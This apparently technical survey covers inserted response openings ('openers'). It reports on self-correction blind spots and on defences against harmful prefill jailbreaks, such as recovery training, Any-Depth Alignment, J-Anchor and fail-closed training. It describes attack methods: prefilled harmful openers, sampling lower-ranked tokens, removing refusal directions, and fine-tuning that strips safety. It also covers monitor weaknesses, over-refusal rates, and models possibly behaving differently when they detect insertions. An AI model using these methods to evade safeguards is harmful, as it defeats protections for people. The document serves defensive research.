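Suppose a deployer has 400 arithmetic questions and a program that reads the answer from each response. The deployer tries the opener "The answer is" and, as an alternative, an instruction to put the answer alone on the last line. All the numbers are invented:

| Result | No opener | Opener | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program can read the answer | 300 (75%) | 396 (99%) | 380 (95%) |
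| The answer is correct, readable or not | 328 (82%) | 288 (72%) | 326 (81.5%) |
| The answer is correct and readable | 246 (61.5%) | 286 (71.5%) | 310 (77.5%) |

The middle row shows that the model gets 40 more questions wrong with the opener, probably because it answers before it has done the working. The score in the last row still rises by 10 points, because the program failed to read 82 correct answers without the opener and can read nearly every response with it. A deployer who saw only those two scores would conclude that the opener had improved the model. The instruction fixes most of the reading problem with only two fewer correct answers, so the deployer should use it instead of the opener.

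## Getting a model to correct a wrong opening

A wrong opener does less harm if the model corrects it in the next sentence. Models often fail to do this even when they could give the right answer, and GPT-4 failed in this way in the snowballing experiments. To measure this failure properly, a tester has to show a model the same error both in its own turn and in the user's message.

### The same error in two places

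*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model corrects the same wrong answer when it appears in the model's own response and when it appears in the user's message. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and the model's response already begins with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes its whole response. In the paper's example, the model ends its turn without a correction in the first version but explains in the second that the answer is 2. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot.

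The benchmark has three sets of errors:

| Test set | Errors | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | Wrong answers to trivial questions, such as a sum that is off by one | 286 |
| GSM8K-SC | Mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into solutions to school mathematics problems | 1,313 |
| PRM800K-SC | Genuine mistakes from solutions that language models wrote | 448 |

Let P(own) be the share of questions that a model ends up answering correctly when the error is in its own turn, and P(user) the share when the error is in the user's message. Then

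blind spot = 1 − P(own) / P(user),

or zero if P(user) is zero. On GSM8K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 1.9% of the time after an error in its own turn and 65.2% of the time after one in the user's message. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971, so it missed about 97% of the corrections it could evidently make.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can make a small gap look large, so the two rates should appear beside it. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B has a blind spot of 88.9%, but the two rates are only 2.0% and 18.1%.

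Tsui warns that errors inserted by a researcher don't show how often models fail to fix their own mistakes. That matters less for openers, which someone else also inserts. A more relevant limitation is that moving the error from the user's turn to the model's also changes what the model has left to do. A model that starts a new response can ignore the wrong answer and solve the problem, while a model whose turn already contains a complete answer may just stop. The gap therefore doesn't prove that models check a user's claims more carefully than their own.

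Whose turn contains the error does seem to matter, though. Tsui averaged the difference between the hidden states in the two versions, then shifted Llama's hidden states towards the user version while the model processed an error in its own turn. Accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, still far below 65.2%. A random shift of the same size had no effect.

### Adding "Wait"

Tsui also tried adding a single word after the error, such as "Wait", which people often write before they correct themselves. These are the average accuracies of the 14 models:

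| Test set | Error in own turn | With "Wait" | With "But" | With "However" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 79.6% | 61.1% | 60.2% | 88.1% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 50.4% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. It barely moved the hidden states towards the user version, so it must work in some other way. Tsui suggests models learned from ordinary text that rechecking often follows such words.

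Every response in the benchmark begins with a mistake, so a model that always abandoned its opening after "Wait" would score well. The scores therefore don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct opening.

### How training produces the blind spot

Tsui attributes models' failure to correct wrong openings to the examples that developers use to turn a base model into a chat model. People write and prefer polished answers, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. In five common datasets of such examples, the median example contained no correction markers (words like "Wait" or "However"). In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning texts are much longer, which explains part of the difference.

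Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning texts, over 98% of them not about mathematics, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy when the error was in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also shrinks the measured blind spot, but most of the improvement comes from the model correcting more of its own errors.

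Training on artificial mistakes has worked less well. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into reasoning texts and trained models to recognise and correct them. The models improved little even on simple tasks, and often repeated a mistake right after catching it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the artificial errors and those the models make themselves. Tsui's result is compatible with this because Tsui tested on inserted errors, which is closer to the situation of a model with a wrong opener.

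Reasoning models usually have a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. A 70B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 91.6% on GSM8K-SC when the error was in its own turn and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. The 8B version is one exception, with a blind spot of 0.49 on the trivial questions.

The difference can also appear within one model. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% across the three sets with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the average to 86.8%. An opener that contains a mistake and also closes the reasoning block may therefore both introduce an error and make the model less likely to correct it.

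### When a bad start locks the model in

In late 2025, Sun, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Well Begun, Half Done* that the same words had much less effect. They had models distilled from R1 solve problems from a mathematics competition and a graduate-level science test, and collected both correct and incorrect solutions. They kept the first 15% of each solution, had the model continue from it eight times, and averaged the accuracy.

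Giving a model the beginning of an incorrect solution lowered its accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and giving it the beginning of a correct one raised accuracy by up to 20.2. Sun and colleagues call this the beginning lock-in effect. The effect was clear when the first 15% of the solution was fixed and changed little beyond 35%. Adding "wait" or "however" after an incorrect beginning recovered at most 9.2 points.

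*Re²*, a 2026 paper on training models to restart their reasoning, also found that making a model continue from the first 20% of an incorrect response significantly lowered its accuracy in most cases, and that longer beginnings lowered it further.

These results don't contradict Tsui's, because the experiments differ in at least three ways. One is that Tsui's openers contain a definite mistake, such as a wrong sum, which the model can find and replace. The first 15% of a failed solution may contain no false statement, only an approach that won't work, and adding "wait" doesn't give the model a better one.

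The models in Sun's experiment may also have been unable to solve some of the problems reliably, whatever opening they were given. Similarly, when Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and put them in the user's message, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Finally, Tsui's 14 models rarely wrote "Wait" unprompted, while R1-distilled models often write such words, so adding one more changes little.

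More recent evidence supports this reading. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut off a reasoning model's failed solutions at ten points and inserted text before letting it continue. Inserting "Wait", a direct instruction to try another way, or the word "turtle" worked about as well as inserting nothing. The same texts worked substantially better in a new user message.

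Jeon and colleagues used this finding to build a correction system that raised average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 37.1% to 55.3%. The new message doesn't account for all of the gain, because the system also learns where to cut a solution, closes any open reasoning block and prompts the model to finish concisely, which helps under a tight token limit. When the limit was doubled, the system's lead over the best rival method shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9.

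Training can weaken lock-in too. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, trained a small R1-distilled model to continue from the beginnings of its own wrong solutions, rewarding it when it still reached the right answer. They then tested it with the first 30% of a solution fixed:

| Model | No fixed start | Start of a wrong solution | Start of a correct solution |
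|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| After training | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

A wrong opener hurt the trained model less, but a correct one also helped it less. This tradeoff might not suit a deployer who relies on correct openers, for example to supply part of a verified solution.

### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the hidden state and multiply the matrices that describe how each step passes it on. The spectral radius ρ of the product is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, applying the product repeatedly eventually shrinks any disturbance. By their theorem, the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1.

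They measure the strength of a correction marker as κ = ‖Δ‖ / (‖h‖ + ‖Δ‖), where h is the hidden state and Δ is the change that the marker makes to it. The marker is supposed to work if and only if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The theorems assume that no step can magnify a disturbance without limit, that each hidden state equals the previous one plus a smooth function, and that the largest eigenvalue occurs only once. The second assumption fits transformers poorly, because they make that kind of update from layer to layer at one token position, while the theory applies it from one token to the next.

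A worse problem is that any marker with an effect meets the condition on markers when ρ ≥ 1, because the right-hand side is then zero or negative. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous there, yet their theory predicts a blind spot only in that region. They check "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where the theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also derives the opposite inequality, κ below the threshold, before reversing it.

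The experiments don't resolve the problems with the theory. The paper reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models, but its figures for the individual models average about 36%. The threshold is therefore no basis for choosing a marker.

### The cost of more checking

Adding "Wait" to every response has a downside, especially with reasoning models. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 1.5B model distilled from R1. The model used words like "wait", "hmm" and "but" an average of 106 times per response, and incorrect responses contained twice as many as correct ones. That alone doesn't show that the words cause errors, since harder problems probably lead to both.

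Ding and colleagues inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that had contained none, and the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. One "wait" can therefore lead to a series of them, and the model may keep rechecking a correct result until it runs out of tokens.

They also blocked the model from generating such words. Across six sets of mathematics problems, responses became 30.6% shorter, while average accuracy barely changed (from 43.9% to 44.0%). Accuracy fell by more than a percentage point on the two hardest competition sets, so some of the checking was probably useful. The test allowed at most 8,192 tokens per response, which penalises long checking more than a looser limit would.

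These results suggest using a marker only when the model has no reasoning block and the opener may contain a specific mistake. It is better to let a reasoning model write its own marker.

The word that marks a correction also appears in the answer, and "Wait" may puzzle the reader. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a small model writes the opener immediately and a larger one continues it. By default, the larger model fixes a wrong opener with one sentence that begins with "Correction:", so the user can easily see which statement to disregard.

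Another option is to have the model review the finished answer in a new session, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes. The model then receives the answer as outside text, which should avoid the blind spot, though the paper doesn't measure that directly. The user has to either wait for the review or see an answer that may change.

### Testing recovery in a deployed system

A tester should start with questions that the system nearly always answers correctly without an opener, so that a failure to recover is unlikely to come from ignorance. The tester then writes a correct and an incorrect opener for each question and runs six versions. The results here are invented, for 200 questions:

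| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No opener | 188 |
| Incorrect opener | 40 |
| Incorrect opener, then "Wait" | 130 |
| Same incorrect text in the user's message | 160 |
| Correct opener | 194 |
| Correct opener, then "Wait" | 182 |

The blind spot is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75, and the marker reduces it to 1 − 130/160, or about 0.19. The marker adds 45 percentage points after an incorrect opener but costs 6 after a correct one. If a share w of the product's openers is incorrect, the marker changes overall accuracy by

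0.45w − 0.06(1 − w),

which is positive only if w is above about 12%. A product whose openers are wrong less often than that would lose accuracy by adding "Wait" to all of them.

As in the tests of compliance and accuracy, the tester should compare results with reasoning on and off, and count tokens and unfinished responses. The tester should also record whether each response openly corrects the opener or gives a different answer later without acknowledging the change.

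Openers with obvious mistakes cover only part of the problem, so the tester also needs openers that start badly without stating anything false. Kim and colleagues used a method that would work here. They chose questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, took one incorrect solution to each, cut it at every 10% of its length from 10% to 90%, and generated 32 continuations from each cut. Plotting accuracy against the length of the fixed beginning shows how quickly the model loses its ability to recover.

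When an agent acts through tools, the tester should also check the state in which it leaves the work, as well as what it writes about the mistake. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, counts corrections and complete recoveries separately. No model completed more than 21% of recoveries unaided in any of the benchmark's three environments. In one of them, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 26% of the errors when given a repair plan but never completed a recovery.

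## Defending refusal against a harmful opening

An API operator can reject openers before the model processes them, a host can check or adjust the model's computation while it generates text, and a developer can train the model to abandon a harmful opener. Only the developer's defence is in the weights, so someone who downloads the model can run it without the other two defences. They can also retrain it, so even the developer's defence only partly survives release.

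### Rejecting openers and screening requests

The simplest defence is to return an error when a request ends with a partial assistant message, as Anthropic's newer models do. This blocks every attack that relies on an unfinished response, whatever its wording, but it also blocks harmless openers such as an opening brace. An operator could allow those by accepting only openers on a short list. Neither rule covers complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation, so the model itself still needs some ability to resist harmful ones.

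An operator can also screen requests with a monitor that reads only the prompt. The monitor may be a separate classifier or a probe on the model's hidden states at the end of the request. An opener can't prevent it from detecting a harmful request, but the monitor will miss harm that is only in the opener.

A monitor may also fail on unfamiliar wording, as Kwon's probe did when its average score for unsafe requests dropped from 0.97 to 0.49. A logistic regression uses whatever best separates its two sets of training examples. If most of the harmful examples are blunt commands, wording separates the sets almost as well as harm does, so the probe will rely partly on wording. An unsafe request phrased as a question or a story then gets a lower score, even if the model represents its harm just as strongly.

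Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlap right after the request and separate clearly only once part of the response exists. Because of this overlap, lowering the monitor's threshold to catch more harmful requests would also flag more harmless ones that sound dangerous.

### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues proposed the training method that most later researchers use as a baseline. Each of their safety recovery examples combines a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal. In one example, a user asks for bomb-making instructions, and the response begins to give a first step, then switches to a refusal.

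The model learns to minimise

0.2 × average of −log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) + 0.8 × average of −log P(y′ | x′),

where y′ is the original model's own answer to a harmless request x′. The second term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests from drifting. The first term covers only the refusal, so the model never learns to produce the harmful tokens that come before it. In half of the cases k is 0 and the refusal comes first as usual. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100.

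After this training, harmful openers of 5 to 40 tokens succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 2.8% to 4.5% of the time, compared with 42% to 57% before. Some attacks that were not part of the training also worked less often. For example, adding an optimised string of text to AdvBench requests worked 19.0% of the time, down from 65.6%. General quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

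Those openers were well within the 100 tokens that the training covered. When Zhang and colleagues gave 500-token openers to a Gemma-2-9B model with the same kind of training, it refused only 58.1% of AdvBench requests, though that is still far more than the ordinary model refused. Training on longer openers would probably help, but an attacker could then use even longer ones.

How quickly the protection fades also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-4B that had this training. A short agreeing opener succeeded at most 1% of the time on either model. With 500-token openers, success rates were 56% to 66% on Llama and 4% to 18% on Qwen.

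### Probabilities and ranks

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, identifies a weakness that longer training openers would not fix. Recovery training makes a refusal the most probable continuation of a harmful opener, but harmful continuations can still rank just below it.

In an invented example, the first token after a harmful opener continues the harmful answer with probability 0.70 and starts a refusal with probability 0.05. After training, the refusal token has probability 0.97 and the harmful token 0.02. The loss is then −log 0.97, or about 0.03, so further training would change little at this position. But the harmful token is now the second most likely, ahead of tens of thousands of others.

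Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can choose tokens other than the most probable one. The paper shows that such a user can still extract harmful content from models with recovery training. This weakness matters little when people use the model through an API, because the operator's software chooses the tokens.

Its remedy is a training penalty on the model's attention to harmful opener tokens. If later predictions depend less on the opener, their whole ranking, not just the top entry, should move closer to what it would be without the opener. Kwon's experiments make this plausible, since blocking attention to an agreeing opener restored some refusals without any training. Across three open models, the penalty improved the average StrongREJECT score under the ranking attack by a factor of up to 4.7. A large relative improvement can still leave a good deal of harmful output.

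### Other ways to train the model

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* improves resistance to openers without training on any. It uses direct preference optimisation on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, and orders the pairs by difficulty. The researchers first let the model answer each request before any safety training. They turn that answer and the two responses into vectors that represent their meaning, and compute

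m = cos(answer, safe response) − cos(answer, unsafe response).

A pair is easy if m is high, because the model's own answer is already closer to the safe response. The researchers sort the pairs from easy to hard, divide them into three groups and train on one group at a time. Within a group, harder pairs enter gradually. After t of T steps, the share of the group in use is

c(t) = √( (1 − c₀²) t/T + c₀² ),

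where c₀ is the starting share. If c₀ is close to zero, half of the group is in use after a quarter of the steps. Preference optimisation also discourages the model from moving too far from a reference model, and here the newly trained model becomes the reference for the next group.

The test fixed the beginning of a known harmful answer as the opener. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No safety training | Standard training | Curriculum |
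|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Rates of 15% to 29% are still too high for developers to rely on the curriculum as their only defence against openers. But it uses the same preference data as standard training, so many developers could improve a step they already take without collecting new data. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero. This may be partly because the researchers started with versions of the models whose safety training had already been removed.

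Gautam and colleagues use consistency training to defend against harmful openers. They record a model's prediction for the first token of its response when there is no opener, then train it to make the same prediction after every token of a harmful opener by minimising the KL divergence between the two. If the model would normally start with a refusal, it learns to start that refusal wherever the opener stops. A small additional loss term trains it on ordinary refusals.

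After this training, openers no longer raised compliance on Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 27B in a test with 50 new pairs of requests and openers. With so few pairs, an effect of several points could have gone unnoticed. Llama's MMLU score fell slightly, from 59.4% to 58.6%. The method also matches probabilities, so the criticism about ranks probably applies to it too. A deployer who relies on harmless openers should check that the trained model still continues them.

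Gautam and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal activity over the prompt, which works against misleading text in the prompt itself. It failed against openers because they leave that activity unchanged, so there was nothing to match. One such method increased the opener's effect on Gemma from 36 points to 80.

Recovery training and consistency training both put the harmful text at the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues instead insert a short harmful passage at random places in a refusal. They find the placement from which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, then train the model to return to the refusal from there. Adversarial training for image classifiers similarly uses the worst inputs that a search can find. Language models trained this way resisted such insertions better and remained competitive with other defences against ordinary openers. Lyu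 and colleagues present the method as a first version, and its random search can miss the worst placements.

### Giving refusal a backup

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, address a different weakness. In many models, removing a single direction from the hidden states is enough to stop refusals, and successful jailbreak prompts tend to suppress that direction. Coalson and Hong want refusal to keep working when part of the mechanism fails.

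Their training runs for ten rounds. In each round they find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. They then remove it from the hidden states, along with every direction from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse anyway. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions so far, each hidden state h becomes

h′ = h − QQᵀh.

The model can no longer use its old ways of refusing, so it has to learn a new one. A second loss term keeps its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's, with nothing removed.

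This defense cut the average attack success rate across five models to 1.6% against six kinds of jailbreak prompt, compared with 11.1% after retraining the same models on safety recovery examples. Openers of 5 to 25 tokens succeeded more often. The defense lowered their average success rate across the five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate stayed at 83.5% to 87.5% on Llama 3 8B. The other four models averaged about 6%.

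Llama 3 8B was also the model the method protected best against jailbreak prompts, which had an average success rate of 0.5%. Having several ways to refuse evidently doesn't help much if the model never starts to refuse. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training on openers.

### Any-Depth Alignment: checking the response as it grows

A host can check for harmful text while the model is writing. Any-Depth Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues, uses the fact that reinserting the assistant header partway through a response often makes a model refuse.

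In the generating form, the host pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the response so far. It adds the assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the host sends the refusal to the user and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original response continues from where it paused. The copy takes little compute because the host reuses its computation for the earlier tokens.

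The probing form also adds the header to a copy, but the model only processes the header once and writes nothing. A logistic regression uses the hidden state there to estimate whether the response is harmful. If so, the host stops the response. Zhang and colleagues trained this probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, with a reading every 25 tokens up to token 500. Its accuracy was above 99.5% on conversations outside its training data.

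It matters where the probe reads the hidden states. As a harmful response grows longer, states at a reinserted header become easier to tell apart from those in harmless conversations, while states at the last written token become harder to distinguish. The probe can also use hundreds of tokens of harmful answer, which a monitor that reads only the prompt cannot. That may be why it generalized to test sets it hadn't trained on, while Kwon's probe did not.

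Zhang and colleagues compared the defences on Gemma-2-9B with 500-token harmful openers. The last column gives refusals or false alarms on the harmless requests in XSTest, without an opener:

| Defence | AdvBench refused | HEx-PHI refused | XSTest refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its response was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
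| Llama Guard 4 (separate classifier) | 94.6% | 93.0% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (separate classifier) | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, generating | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probing | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

The low figures in the last column for the classifiers and Any-Depth Alignment include only the false alarms that the defence adds. Users would also face Gemma's own refusals, which affect 14% of requests. The results against openers don't have this problem.

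How well the generating form works depends on how readily the model already refuses. It did poorly on a DeepSeek model with weak refusal training, where the probing form still caught nearly everything. On Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the refusal rate after a 500-token opener to over 95%. It also works without access to hidden states, which some hosts don't provide.

With either form, the user may receive some harmful text before a check stops the response. A host can limit this by running the first check at the end of the opener, before the model writes anything.

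### J-Anchor: restoring the refusal signal

J-Anchor, from Yang and colleagues, changes the model's hidden states so that the model refuses by itself instead of having its response stopped. It builds on the observation that a harmful opener weakens the model's refusal signal, and uses the signal from before the opener as its anchor.

The host scores refusal and harm along the same directions that Yang and colleagues used to track the fading signal. Each score is the number of standard deviations above the average for 500 harmless conversations. When a request arrives, the host takes both scores at the assistant header, which the opener can't affect.

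A gate then determines whether to intervene. It takes the larger of the refusal score and the harm score at each of three layers and averages the three results. If the average is 0.75 or less, the model answers normally.

If the gate opens, each refusal direction i gets a target:

targetᵢ = ρ × max(refusal scoreᵢ at the header, harm score at the header),

where ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At every token of the opener, J-Anchor compares the current score with the target and adds any shortfall back to the hidden state. It does this across a broad band of middle and later layers. While the model writes its own tokens, J-Anchor steps in only when the score falls below its original value at the header.

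Suppose the refusal score at the header is 1.5, the harm score there is 2.0, and ρ is 3. The target is then 3 × 2.0 = 6.0. If the refusal score at some token of the opener is 0.7, J-Anchor adds the missing 5.3. Later, a score of 1.8 at one of the model's own tokens needs no correction because it is above 1.5, but a score of 1.2 triggers another push towards 6.0. The term "restoration" therefore understates the correction, since the target is two or three times the stronger of the two original signals.

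On Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, J-Anchor reduced the success rate of short agreeing openers from 54–89% to at most 3.8%, and that of 500-token openers from 83–94% to at most 2.5%. It protected a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, less well, with 11.5% success on StrongREJECT. The probing form of Any-Depth Alignment did better than J-Anchor on Qwen3-8B but worse on Gemma 4, where 7% to 9% of long openers succeeded.

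Yang and colleagues tested J-Anchor with parts removed. Without the gate, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43% because the method interfered with harmless answers. When they used one fixed target for all requests, refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 6.4% to 42.0%. When they left the harm score out of the target, 9% to 24% of long openers succeeded, compared with at most 1% when it was included.

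When J-Anchor corrected only the model's own tokens, attacks succeeded 1% to 5% of the time, compared with 7% to 18% when it corrected only the opener. Kwon, by contrast, found that adding a harm signal to the generated tokens alone restored almost no refusals. But Kwon added the signal to only a few tokens after the opener, while J-Anchor continues to the end of the response and applies a stronger correction whenever the signal is weak.

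The gate is a monitor that reads only the prompt, so it has the same weaknesses as other monitors of that kind. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B, an automated attacker led the model towards a harmful request over several turns, and the researchers then added a 500-token opener. The gate opened in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful response, compared with 13 of the 16 in which it stayed shut.

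### What the defences cost

Published figures for over-refusal disagree, sometimes wildly. Yang and colleagues tested Any-Depth Alignment alongside J-Anchor and scored the results with two judges, a classifier called WildGuard and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are the shares of harmless XSTest requests that each judge counted as refused:

| Model and judge | No defence | Any-Depth, generating | Any-Depth, probing | J-Anchor |
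|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuard | 7.6% | 40.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek | 6.8% | 11.6% | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, WildGuard | 12.0% | 37.6% | 60.4% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, DeepSeek | 9.2% | 18.8% | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, WildGuard | 6.0% | 48.0% | 40.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, DeepSeek | 4.4% | 20.4% | 4.8% | 6.8% |

J-Anchor is clearly better than the probing form on the two newer models when WildGuard is the judge, but the probing form is slightly better on all three models when DeepSeek is. The generating form does badly with both judges, and much worse than Zhang and colleagues reported. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues searched for a broader list of refusal phrases on harmless requests, which would cause more false alarms. A host should label a sample of stopped responses by hand before choosing between these methods.

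Recovery training gives equally mixed results. Yang and colleagues found that it raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests only from 7.6% to 10.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. Coalson and Hong found that it cut compliance with 50 such requests from 98% to 26% on Llama 3 8B, but left Gemma-2-9B at 100%. Their own method kept Llama 3 8B at 92%, but it had an advantage because its training data included other XSTest requests. The increase in refusals of harmless requests seems to depend heavily on the model and on how many harmless examples the developer includes in training.

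The defenses mostly preserve reasoning accuracy. With J-Anchor, accuracy on two sets of 100 mathematics problems stayed within about three points of the undefended model when DeepSeek graded the answers, which is within the noise for sets of that size. The probing form did not lower accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Qwen3.5-4B it lowered accuracy from 94% to 86% on the easier set and from 92% to 80% on the harder one. Yang and colleagues had to train new probes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and these apparently stopped some harmless solutions. A separate classifier can also flag harmless material. Llama Guard 4 flagged 13.2% of the MMLU questions that Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B.

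Any-Depth Alignment's probe adds about 25 milliseconds per check, roughly the time to write one token, however long the response is. Checking every 100 tokens adds about 1% to generation time, and checking every 25 adds about 4%. The version that generates text writes up to 20 tokens per check, so it adds as much as 20% when checking every 100 tokens and 80% when checking every 25. A separate classifier must reprocess the whole response, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds at 10,000 tokens. J-Anchor adds only some vector arithmetic at each layer, so its delay should be small, but Yang and colleagues give no measurement.

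### When users hold the weights

A user who runs a downloaded model can leave out J-Anchor, Any-Depth Alignment or a separate classifier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their method only where an operator controls the software that runs the model.

Trained defences are included when someone downloads a model, but further training can remove them, even by accident. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate after 100-token openers fell from 90% to 10% after just 50 steps of training on ordinary harmless instructions. Many people who adapt open models train them for far more than 50 steps.

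A user can also remove refusal directions from the hidden states without any training. Fail-closed training protects best against this. Coalson and Hong measured an average attack success rate of 2.5% after the removal, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for the other trained defences, but the rate reached 17% on Llama 3 8B with one way of finding the direction. They didn't measure how well fail-closed training holds up after retraining.

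Hosts that let customers fine-tune a model are in a better position because they keep control of the software and can continue to run a probe on the customer's version. On Gemma-2-9B, the probing form still caught over 99% of 100-token openers after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and about 90% after training on harmful data. A host can also restrict the fine-tuning itself. Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first few response tokens while training Llama 2 to summarise conversations. The model's rate of harmful output rose to 3.2%, compared with 23.4% after normal fine-tuning, and its summaries were nearly as good.

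### Choosing a defence

The best defence depends mainly on who controls the software that runs the model. Researchers have mostly tested these defences one at a time, so anyone who combines them should retest compliance with both harmful and harmless requests.

| Setting | Main defence | Worth adding | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed API | Reject partial assistant messages | Recovery or consistency training, because users may still be able to insert complete assistant messages; a probe at reinserted headers | Harmful requests in wording that the monitors miss |
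| Hosted open model | Any-Depth Alignment's probing form, with the first check at the end of the opener | J-Anchor if the probe stops too many harmless answers; a separate classifier if the host gives no access to hidden states | Users can download the same model and run it without these checks |
| Released open model | Recovery training with long openers and a penalty on attention to harmful ones | Fail-closed training, to make refusal harder to remove | Retraining can undo all of it, so the developer should decide on release as if users could switch refusal off |

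## Whether a model can tell that its opening was inserted

Prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone inserted or edited text in its own turn. It matters when testing models with inserted text, because a model that recognises the insertion may behave differently than it would after writing the same words itself. It also matters when asking a model why it began an answer as it did, because the model may give reasons for words it did not write.

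A model has no direct record of who wrote its turn, because its computation depends only on the tokens. It can detect an inserted opener only if the text differs from what it would probably have written, so it cannot detect one that exactly matches what it would have written.

### A test with harmless preferences

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tests whether models can tell that an opener was inserted by using questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. Harmful openers would be a poor test, because a model may reject harmful text without recognising that someone inserted it. The researchers wrote 1,527 questions, asked each model every question in seven wordings, and kept only those where the model chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these stable preferences, and eight models had enough to test.

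The researchers then inserted text arguing for the option that the model did not prefer. They tried three places, with these results for Opus 4.5:

| Place | Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The start of a line of reasoning, cut off mid-sentence | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Answer | About the first 25 words, also cut off | 35% | 28% | 12% |
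| Earlier turn | A complete answer, after which the user asks for a final choice | 9% | 4% | 28% |

To measure detection, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether any of its text had come from someone else. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. As a control, they asked the same question about conversations with no insertion, and Opus 4.5 never answered "not me".

The last two columns separate detection from resistance, which means reaching a different conclusion from the one the inserted text was leading to. The two were almost uncorrelated across models and conditions (r = 0.08). In one conversation, the inserted opening praised a weekend in the city. Opus 4.5 continued the praise for a paragraph, then turned to the pleasures of the countryside and chose the countryside, its usual preference. When asked afterwards, it answered that all the text was its own.

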